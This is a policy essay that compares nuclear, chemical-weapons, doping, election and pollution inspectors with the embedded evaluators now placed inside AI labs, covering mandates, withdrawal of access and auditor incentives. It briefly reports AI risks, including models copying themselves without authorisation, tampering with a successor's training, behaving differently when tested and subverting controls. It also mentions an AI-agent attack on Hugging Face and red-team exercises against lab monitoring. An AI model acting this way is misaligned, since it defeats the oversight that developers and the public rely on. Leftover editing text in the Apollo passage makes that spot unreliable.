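# How on-site human inspectors fail, and what that means for inspecting AI labs

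## What on-site inspectors do and who now works inside AI companies

An on-site inspector goes to a place to check in person whether somebody there is keeping a rule or an agreement. The inspected party is the state, company, athlete or government whose conduct the inspector checks. The mandate is the law, treaty or contract that sets what the inspector may enter, see, copy and publish. Restaurant and nuclear inspectors both have mandates, though a nuclear inspector's may run to hundreds of pages.

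Most inspectors visit a site for a few hours or weeks, look around, and take samples or copies. They have to reconstruct from records what happened while they were away. A resident inspector works at the site for months or years. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at the country's operating nuclear power plants, and federal examiners have desks inside the largest American banks. Residents learn details such as which alarm is always false and which manager gives straight answers, but they also make friends at the site, which is a problem.

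### Who sends the inspectors

The inspector's employer matters at least as much as the length of the stay. A rival state may send its own officers, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they inspected each other's missile bases in the late 1980s. A treaty body, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna, employs inspectors on behalf of all its members, including the one under inspection. A domestic regulator is part of the government of the country where the site is located, and it can usually fine the site or close it. A private auditor is a firm that the inspected party hires and normally pays. An invited observer comes at the host's request, cannot compel anything, and can have an effect only through publicity.

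An inspector's weakness depends on who employs them. A rival government's officers have strong reasons to look hard, but few people outside that government will trust their findings. An invited observer can be strictly neutral, but the host can still send them home.

*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026), a short study hosted by Uppsala University, gives a rough count of who does the checking in arms control. It covers 99 verification mechanisms from 31 agreements dating from 1959 to 2015. About four in five were party-on-party, meaning that states checked each other with their own people. This was the arrangement for 58 of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements (95%), but only 53% of the 38 in multilateral agreements. A body created by the treaty did the checking in 26% of the multilateral mechanisms, and an outside body did it in 21%.

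In a challenge inspection, one party to a treaty accuses another and demands an inspection of any place it suspects. International bodies carry out 9 of the 13 challenge mechanisms in the dataset, but only 21% of all mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that institutional credibility matters in adversarial situations. That may be right, but thirteen cases are not many, and the pattern could have another explanation. Challenge inspections appear mostly in large multilateral treaties, which tend to have a standing inspectorate anyway. The count also covers only what the agreements provide for, not how well the inspections went.

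For AI, the same study recommends starting with "bilateral government-to-lab oversight" and building an international inspectorate over the longer term. The advice may be sensible, but it doesn't follow from the data. Arms control agreements bind states to each other, while a government that inspects a company on its own soil is a domestic regulator backed by courts and police.

### Four inspecting professions

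Arms control inspectors check whether states are keeping their promises about weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency compare a country's nuclear material with its declared accounts. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit chemical plants and watch the destruction of stockpiles. Under bilateral treaties, the inspectors are usually officers from the other country.

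Doping control officers collect urine and blood from athletes, often at the athlete's home and early in the morning. They work for national anti-doping agencies, sports federations or event organisers, all under the World Anti-Doping Code. The officer watches the athlete give the sample, the athlete seals the bottles as the officer directs, and a laboratory analyses the sample.

Election monitors watch the campaign, the voting and the count, and then publish a judgement, but they cannot overturn a result. Intergovernmental organisations such as the European Union and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe and charities such as the Carter Center send monitors, nearly always at the host government's invitation.

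Food safety inspectors check whether food is fit to eat and whether its makers keep the plant clean. Most work for a national or local regulator. In the United States, a slaughterhouse can operate only when a federal inspector is present, while inspectors may visit a biscuit factory only once every few years.

### Capture, resource starvation and legal obstruction

All four professions have failed, sometimes badly, and three causes come up again and again.

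Capture means that inspectors come to serve the inspected party's interests because of money, career prospects, friendship or dependence. Suppose an inspector at a poultry plant hopes to become its quality manager next year. She finds a contaminated conveyor, which should stop the line, but records it as a minor defect. This is capture even though nobody bribed her and she may not think of it as a favour.

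Resource starvation means that an inspectorate has too few people, too little money or too little skill to do what its mandate requires. For example, if a town has 6,000 restaurants and two honest, thorough inspectors who each make 500 visits a year, they will visit each restaurant once every six years on average.

Legal obstruction means using law, contracts or procedure to refuse, delay, narrow or discredit an inspection. Suppose an inspector asks to enter Building 7 of a chemical plant, and the company's lawyers reply that the building is not part of the plant as defined in the permit. A court rules for the inspector eight months later, but by then the building is empty.

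Capture, underfunding and obstruction need different remedies but can look alike from outside, although obstruction tends to leave a written record. A captured inspectorate and an underfunded one may both report no problems for years, but a bigger budget will fix only the underfunded one.

### What there is to inspect at an AI lab

An AI lab, or frontier developer, is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Its office looks like any other, since most of what an inspector would examine is on computers or in another state. The most tangible part is the thousands of chips in data centres. A training run is the computation on those chips, often weeks long, that produces or improves a model. During a run, engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and an inspector can test these as well as the finished model. Logs record what models did and what the company's monitoring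 software flagged.

Labs use new models internally for their own coding and research, sometimes long before the public gets them. Safety procedures cover matters such as who looks at an alarm, who can halt a training run, and whether monitoring reaches every copy of a model in use. Staff know which procedures people actually follow.

An outsider can check some of these much better than others. In *Verification of Frontier AI*, the UN Scientific Advisory Board says outsiders could verify, now or in the near future, the amount, allocation and location of computing power, the origin of training data, and compliance with safety testing protocols. But the board judged the techniques for reading models' inner workings too unreliable to prove anything to a second party. It treats human-led audits as one of four methods, alongside software records that are hard to falsify, hardware that attests to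 its own activity, and protection for whistleblowers, and it notes that audits need some access and trust to begin with. So an inspector can hope to establish that a lab ran the safety tests it promised to run, but it is harder to establish whether the model is safe, which the lab itself may not know.

Until recently, outside testers often saw only one item on this list, the final checkpoint. The lab gave it to them shortly before release, and they tried to find out what it could do. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which itself tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, sets out three things that such testing misses.

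- Some of the most severe risks may arise while the company is using a model internally. A model with aims its developers did not intend might set up unauthorised copies of itself inside the company, or tamper with the training of its successor.
- Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, controls and norms, and nobody can read those off the model.
- Models can notice that somebody is testing them, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence than it looks.

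text's absence of one, so none needs fixing.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
Apollo's main example is the July 2026 attack in which AI agents run by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The trouble arose much earlier in development, so no test of the final checkpoint could have caught it. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has pointed to another gap, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Companies run an agent's model inside other software, called a harness, and a good harness can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Anyone who tests the model without its harness may therefore misjudge the agent.

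Apollo was working to become an embedded evaluator when it made this argument, so it had a stake in the conclusion. Still, the results of short visits support the argument. The nonprofit evaluator METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking the internal monitoring and security systems of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In October it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Testing a released model from outside would probably not have found them, because the public has no access to those systems.

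Most of this supports giving inspectors deep access, but only part of it is a reason to have them work in the building, since a company can hand over its logs on a laptop. Being on site mostly adds conversation and the chance of coming across something inspectors would never have known to ask for. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said of employees, "They help you find your blind spots."

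### Who is inside which company in December 2026

AI companies call their resident inspectors embedded evaluators or embedded assessors. The current arrangements go back to a series of promises in September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face attack alarmed the field. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in an essay that every frontier developer give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators (quoted at length in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for anyone else.

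Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on September 12 (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Elon Musk also backed the plan, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. That promise is looser because it doesn't specify how much the evaluators get to see.

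Anthropic moved first, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a six-person METR team employee-like access. The team has company hardware, workspace and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. According to IT之家, Anthropic also encourages employees to share information with the team as they would with those staff. Anthropic does not pay METR for the work. It also named SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

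Five days after the announcement, METR published a lighter kind of review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal document under review, and their engagement predated the new terms.

Anthropic compared the new arrangement to that of resident bank examiners, and Amodei's essay had already cited banking as a precedent. The comparison is fair for the daily routine, since both kinds of inspector have a desk on the premises and time to learn how the place works. It fails on authority. A bank examiner is a public official whom the bank cannot dismiss, and the examiner's agency can penalise the bank. METR's six people are at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to have them, and Gyges objects that the company can revoke whatever authority they have. Of the five kinds of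 employer, METR comes closest to the one that sends invited observers, since it is unpaid, is there by consent, and depends on what it publishes for its influence.

OpenAI followed on November 16. OpenAI, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, named four organisations.

Apollo Research has the largest team whose size is public, with six people for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). They will look for subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or the controls on them. They will ask whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether anyone monitoring the model's reasoning would notice.

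METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward), including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It has also provisionally agreed to do another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks on site at OpenAI from early December. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar conduct in its models. Transluce takes no payment, and the two organizations intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027. The pilot is closer to a long visit than a residency, because a resident inspector stays for months.

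Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, will help monitor and debug training runs. It plans to publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That seems right, because someone who reports mainly to the company being inspected is a consultant, even if the advice is useful.

Few outsiders think that these four agreements fulfill what Altman promised. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Von Arx told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and the choice of partners but concludes that the pilots fall short of the September pledge. He also notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord without mentioning that pledge. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that no standards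 yet exist for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time.

In November METR published a report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had supplied internal data and documents for it. METR found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that the use of AI in research accounted for most of the acceleration. A British House of Commons committee then asked about the passages redacted from the public version. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company broadly agreed with the conclusions but would not provide the unredacted text.

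Other developers are further behind. Google DeepMind and Meta joined OpenAI and Anthropic in an earlier METR study of what newly trained models could get away with inside the companies that built them, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. Neither Google DeepMind nor Meta appears to have announced a resident team since, and nor does Musk's AI company. No lab is known to have let in a rival's staff as inspectors, although parties to arms control agreements most commonly inspect each other. None of the teams announced so far comes from a government. Anthropic plans to set out how governments might help by December 15, 2026, according to EconoTimes, including who funds embedded evaluators, what they can see and how they stay independent.

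## Securing a right of entry that cannot be withdrawn

The first task in any inspection is to write the mandate, usually while everyone is still on good terms. Whether it holds up later, when the inspected party wants the inspectors to leave, depends on four clauses, which set out where inspectors may go, who may inspect, who can end the arrangement, and the consequences of refusing.

### Which places inspectors may enter

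Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had promised not to build nuclear weapons and agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check its nuclear material. Before 1991, inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad twice a year to check the material there against Iraq's accounts. They checked only the areas Iraq had declared, which were two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Thorne's *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) notes that these areas took up not much more than a quarter of the site. Demetrius Perricos, who led the first inspection team after the Gulf War, had not expected the centre to be so large. It was "not just the three or four buildings that safeguards inspectors had visited", he said in remarks reproduced by the Washington Institute, an American think tank.

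Iraq had been running a weapons programme in the other buildings and at other sites. In April 1991 the UN Security Council gave the IAEA far wider powers as a condition of the ceasefire. By the autumn, inspectors had established that Iraq had worked on three methods of enriching uranium, held nearly 400 tonnes of unreported natural uranium, and secretly made six grams of plutonium. They also had a progress report on the design of a bomb. Baute, who ran the IAEA's Iraq office, estimates in *Timeline Iraq* (2004) that the programme had gone undetected for a decade.

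The earlier inspectors counted the declared material, which nearly everyone thought was their job. Lawyers have since argued that the IAEA's agreements always allowed it to look for undeclared material as well. If they are right, custom had narrowed the mandate more than the text of the agreements did.

The Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the IAEA's board approved in 1997, put the wider task in writing. A state that accepts it must also report its uranium ore, the enrichment equipment it makes or trades, and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors may ask to visit places the state has not declared. They must give at least 24 hours' notice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*.

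This is still not a right to go anywhere at any time. The US State Department told the Senate in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002) that the IAEA may not check the new declarations "mechanistically or systematically", and that states can insist on managed access, meaning rules that let inspectors check a fact without seeing unrelated secrets.

Baute thinks that Iraq could not have done most of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha if inspectors had had the protocol's powers in 1991. That is plausible, because inspectors were already on the site. It is less clear that the protocol would have exposed Tarmiya, an enrichment plant that Iraq passed off as a transformer factory, because inspectors would have needed some reason to ask about it.

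The American version of the protocol also lets the United States exclude any activity or location of "direct national security significance", and the United States alone decides what qualifies. The IAEA lost nothing by agreeing to this, because the treaty does not oblige nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards at all. In a mandate meant to bind the inspected party, the same clause would let that party exclude activities or locations from inspection whenever it liked.

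An inspection mandate for an AI lab could easily repeat the Tuwaitha mistake. If it covers only "released models", inspectors may examine those carefully while the company uses a stronger one internally, on chips in the same data centre. A safer clause would cover every model above a stated size, including models still in training, wherever they run and whoever uses them.

### Which people may inspect

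States can reject individual IAEA inspectors. In September 2023 Iran used this right to bar several experts on uranium enrichment. Together with an earlier removal, this excluded about a third of the core group of the most experienced inspectors assigned to the country, according to *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (Grossi, 2023). Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, called the move "disproportionate and unprecedented" but conceded that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it. Iran's nuclear chief said the inspectors had "politically oriented agendas" (Davenport, *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*, 2023). The IAEA's board met in November and took no action.

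Iran had made it less likely that an inspector in an enrichment plant would notice something odd, though it had not closed any site.

Some kind of veto is probably unavoidable, since no state will admit a person it believes to be a spy, and an AI lab will want to keep out anyone who is about to join a competitor. But a mandate can limit the damage by allowing objections only before an appointment, capping their number, or keeping an inspector in place until a replacement with the same skills arrives. The Additional Protocol made a modest start by treating a state's silence for three months as consent to an inspector, but it kept the veto.

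The inspected party can also dispute whether the people at the door are really inspectors. On the night of September 4, 2018, three people from a private testing company came to the Hangzhou home of the Chinese swimmer Sun Yang to test him on behalf of FINA, the international swimming federation. The officer in charge had a company identity card and a general letter of authority from FINA, which named neither Sun nor the members of the team. After a nurse drew blood, Sun noticed the third member, an assistant, taking photographs of him. The assistant turned out to have only an ordinary national identity card. Sun's side also questioned the nurse's papers. After hours of argument, a guard broke the container of a blood sample with a hammer, and the team left without a sample that a laboratory could test.

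The case then took more than three years.

- In January 2019 a FINA panel cleared Sun, finding that the team had lacked proper credentials, so that the test had never validly begun.
- The World Anti-Doping Agency appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport. In February 2020 the court found the credentials adequate and banned Sun for eight years. This was his second violation.
- In December 2020 Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court threw out that award, because the president of the arbitration panel had posted hostile tweets about Chinese people. It did not rule on the credentials.
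- A new panel heard the case and in June 2021 imposed a ban of four years and three months. The Swiss court rejected Sun's final appeal in February 2022.

The arbitrators thought that an athlete who doubts a tester's papers should give the sample, let the officer keep it, and complain afterwards. That seems right, because a sample can be thrown out later if the complaint succeeds, but nobody can go back and take one. Still, Sun's objection was plausible enough for the first panel to accept it. The testing company could have avoided the dispute by giving each member of the team a document with their name, their role and the athlete's name. A good mandate lists exactly what each inspector must show and provides that the inspection continues during any dispute about credentials.

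### Who can end the arrangement

Election observers have the weakest mandate of the four professions. The members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) promised in 1990 to invite observers to each other's elections, without specifying how many. For Russia's parliamentary election in September 2021, the OSCE's election office judged it needed 80 observers for the campaign and another 420 for the days around the vote. Russia, citing the pandemic, offered it places for 50, plus 10 for the OSCE's parliamentary assembly. On August 4 both bodies announced they would send no observers.

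Staying away was defensible, because sixty observers could not have said much about a country with more than 90,000 polling stations, and their presence might have looked like an endorsement. But voters lost the main international report on the election, while Russia suffered some bad publicity and could accurately say that it had invited observers. A company could limit an embedded team in much the same way by issuing only two badges, so a mandate needs a minimum headcount or a rule that lets the inspectors decide how many people to send.

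Iran's inspections had a much firmer legal basis, but most of them have stopped anyway. Some of the access had always been voluntary, because Iran signed the Additional Protocol in 2003 but never brought it into force. Iran applied it provisionally instead, and stopped in February 2021. Since then, inspectors have had no access to the workshops that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The IAEA therefore cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has, according to its June report to its board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

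The remaining access came from Iran's basic safeguards agreement, which the IAEA says nobody can suspend under any circumstances. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared facilities. On November 20 the IAEA's board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium stockpile, and Iran terminated the Cairo agreement the same day.

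A second round of American and Israeli strikes began on February 28, 2026. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi expected inspections to go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But Tehran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final deal, as The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran* reported. By late November those sites were still closed. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reported that Grossi told the board his inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter.

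The material at issue includes an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. Grossi has said that could be enough for as many as ten bombs. The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks on such material, but nobody has made one since June 2025. Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran disclosed that month. They were due to visit on the day the bombing began, and the IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is. These details come from *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*, an Associated Press story published by Naharnet.

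Iran replies that it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear sites again. Its ambassador to the IAEA said that holding Iran responsible for the disruption amounted to blaming the victim, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Press TV is Iran's state broadcaster, but the argument has some force. The inspectors left because of the bombs, and a country under attack may reasonably worry that an inspection report will help an attacker choose targets. But the attacks don't fully explain the lack of access. The IAEA listed 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 strikes had not touched. Three were units at Bushehr, and a year later the agency reported that it had no access to the other ten.

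A clause that forbids withdrawal cannot stop a host from shutting inspectors out, but it is worth having because it puts a host that does so in breach. The IAEA has been able to say publicly that it can no longer vouch for the nuclear material. An invited observer who is shut out can only say that the host changed its mind.

### What a refusal costs

On paper, the Chemical Weapons Convention has one of the strongest access clauses in arms control. An accused state has no right to refuse a challenge inspection. The treaty body's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a vote of three quarters of its members, as Trapp explained in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019). The council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, and the accusing state needs only 11 members to withhold theirs.

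No state has demanded a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it, and Cuba accused the United States, but neither accuser asked for one.

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that states don't use the right when a great power protects the violator. This fits Syria, which Russia protected, better than it fits the American accusations against Iran. The voting rules suggest that a protector would struggle to keep inspectors out but might help block a response to their findings, so an accuser could get an inspection that leads to no action. Most decisions on what to do about the findings need two thirds of the council, or 28 votes, so 14 members can block them.

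An accuser has other reasons to hold back. It may have to reveal how it got its information. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because somebody has moved the evidence, the accused state can claim they have cleared it, and the council can make the accuser pay for an abusive request. States can also use gentler methods. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can ask the council to clarify a doubt about another member, and can seek a special session of all the members if 60 days pass without an answer. Trapp, who spent 13 years in senior posts at the treaty body, judges that informal clarification, technical help and deadlines worked well until the war in Syria.

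Some of the disuse may therefore be a good sign. But a right that nobody has used becomes harder to use, because the first request will look extraordinarily hostile. Masterson (2021), in *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use*, suggests that the lack of precedent may have led the Assad government to think it could keep and use some chemical weapons without much risk. Nobody can check what Assad was thinking, but his government did keep using them after it joined the convention. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have demanded an inspection in April 2018 instead of launching airstrikes.

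Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that a future AI treaty include automatic triggers, so that an unusual pattern of computing would set off an inspection without any government having to make an accusation. This would not solve the problem of what happens after the inspectors report.

Doping control and meat inspection handle refusal better. An athlete who refuses a test without a compelling reason faces a ban comparable to the one for a serious doping offence, so a guilty athlete gains little by refusing. A meat company that locks the federal inspector out of an American slaughterhouse has to close the plant. In both cases the penalty for refusal comes quickly and is at least as bad as the penalty for what the inspector might have found. Iran shows the limit of this approach. By late 2025 it had already suffered bombing and the return of UN sanctions, so it had less to lose by keeping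 inspectors out.

### What AI laws give an inspector

The resident teams now inside AI companies are all there by contract or informal agreement, and the company can end the arrangement. In METR's earlier pilot with four developers, a company could have left without any public announcement. Access required by law continues even if the company changes its mind, and a court can enforce it.

No law written specifically for frontier AI yet gives an inspector a clear right to enter a lab. The table sets out the main laws and two American proposals: a Senate bill and a plan in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

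| Law or proposal | What officials can get | Entry to premises | Price of refusal or breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Documents, and access to the model for testing, including source code | No | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety framework, incident reports, summaries of risk assessments for internal use | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
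| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports | No | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Senate bill) | Code, training data, model weights and other material on request | Not stated | At least $1 million a day, and no right to deploy |
| ARI blueprint (proposal) | Tests of models and examination of safety practices by government staff | Implied by its banking model | Government penalties |

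The EU has the strongest powers already in law. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. If a company's documents leave doubts, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for refusing. But these powers only give access to the model through a technical connection. They would not let an expert sit with the engineers who watch the alarms and check whether they are still watching them.

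The AI Act may provide another right of entry when a company sells a product built on its own model, such as a chatbot. In that case, the Act also gives the Commission's AI Office the powers of a product safety authority, which under the EU's general rules on products include unannounced inspections and entry to business premises. It is doubtful how far these powers would extend to the development of an unreleased model, and EU officials cannot enter a building in San Francisco without American consent.

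California and New York mainly require companies to publish and report. Under SB 53, a large developer must disclose how much it used outside evaluators, but it doesn't have to use any. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required a yearly independent audit from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The fines are also small relative to the companies' revenue. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and for them the maximum fine for a violation is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

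US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid developers from deploying an advanced model without taking part. This is close to the slaughterhouse rule, but it leaves a gap for models that a company intends to use only internally.

ARI would close that gap by counting internal use as deployment. Its plan covers companies that have begun training a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Government staff would test the models, while a standing team, which ARI compares to the Federal Reserve's supervisors at the largest banks, would examine how the company works. A separate emergency power could halt development briefly before a court had to rule. ARI also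 says the Trump administration regularly prevents releases using criteria it has not specified. This gives companies a strong reason to help government testers, but the testers have no defined right that would outlast a change of policy.

The US law that implements the Additional Protocol already contains a workable entry clause for private companies, because it had to cover IAEA visits to private property. Inspectors must show credentials, each visit needs its own written notice naming them, and if the owner refuses entry, the government can ask a judge for a warrant. Congress could adapt these rules for AI without inventing much.

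### Whether to accept voluntary access in the meantime

One argument for accepting access that a lab can withdraw is that it can start sooner. METR's team was working inside Anthropic the month after Dario Amodei promised access. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until more than five years later.

Voluntary access is also deeper, at least at Anthropic, where METR's team can see more than any law in the table provides. And legislators don't yet know what a good mandate for an AI lab would require. ARI itself thinks there is no healthy market in independent verification today. A few resident teams could find out which logs matter and which promises can be checked, and a later law could use what they learn.

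Accepting inspection voluntarily can also persuade others to accept it. The United States agreed to the Additional Protocol although the treaty did not require it to, partly to show other countries that inspection would not put them at a commercial disadvantage. According to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, the U.S. decision was a significant factor in many states' early decisions to sign, and 61 had signed by March 2002. The State Department wrote this while asking the Senate to ratify the protocol, so it had reason to stress the benefits, but the claim is believable.

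One argument against voluntary access is that it tends to disappear when outsiders most want it. Iran applied the same protocol voluntarily and stopped when relations soured. Voluntary access also comes only from companies willing to give it, which may not be the ones that most need inspecting. Perhaps most seriously, it can reduce the pressure on legislators, because a company with six evaluators in the building can argue that no law is needed. There is no good evidence yet on whether this is happening with AI. Amodei has called for legislation as well as voluntary access, which slightly weakens this concern in Anthropic's case.

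On balance, evaluators should take the access, because it is available now and the alternative for the next year or two is mostly paperwork. But they should negotiate the terms for ending it as carefully as the terms of entry. A contract could require either side to give 60 days' notice before ending the arrangement, and could let the evaluators announce the ending and give their reasons. It could also let them finish and publish any inquiry already under way, set a minimum team size, and allow the company to object to a person only before that person starts. The company could still end the inspection, but it would have to do so publicly and leave the inspectors on site for another two months.

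## Choosing and paying the inspectors

A guaranteed right of entry achieves little if the inspector has a reason not to report what is inside, and the simplest reason is money. Suppose a factory pays an audit firm $1,000 a year to check its chimneys, and three other firms in town offer the same service. If the auditor reports a violation, the factory can hire another firm next year. If the auditor overlooks it, the auditor keeps the client, and other factories may hear that the auditor is easy to work with. Over a few years, lenient firms take customers from strict ones and end up doing most of the audits.

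In much private auditing, the party being audited pays the auditor. Companies hire the accountants who sign off their books, and sellers of bonds pay the agencies that rate them. The usual defence is that an auditor caught lying would lose its reputation and then its business. This deters lying where lies tend to come out, but usually nobody checks the auditor's work.

### The Gujarat experiment

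The best evidence on choosing and paying inspectors comes from Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Government inspections there had failed to enforce the pollution limits, so in 1996 the state's High Court ordered the plants most likely to pollute to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid a private firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year and measure what came out of the chimneys and drains.

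The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. Each team could audit no more than 15 plants a year and had to renew its certificate every two years. An auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate, which would also void its reports for other plants.

These rules did very little. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all said the audits were unreliable before the experiment began. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Plants that disclosed a fee had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently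 not taking all the samples. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review, so nobody was likely to lose a certificate.

The researchers and the regulator then randomly chose about half of the 473 plants that had to submit audits in two industrial regions and changed the system for them. The new rules applied in 2009 and 2010.

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
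- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made back-checks, which are second, independent measurements that test whether the first inspector told the truth. They went unannounced to a random 20% of the sites and measured the same pollutants at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges never audited this class of plant themselves, so they had no clients to protect.
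- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the back-checkers to plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but the back-checkers found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' dust readings were just under the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings under the old system falsely showed compliance.

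Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports for the two groups of plants, they found that the same firms reported more honestly under the new rules. This is strong evidence that a shortage of honest or competent auditors was not the old system's main problem.

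A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If pollution followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit.

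The main limitation is that the researchers tested the changes as one package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. A plant can still secretly pay a better-paid auditor for a good report if nobody checks the auditor's work, and even with back-checks, auditors known to be lenient still get more work if plants choose who audits them. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. Weaker, non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped on its own.

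The pool was also temporary and was funded with money raised for the study, so nobody had to persuade the plants to pay into it. The new rules did not end false reporting. Under them, 39% of dust readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of back-check readings.

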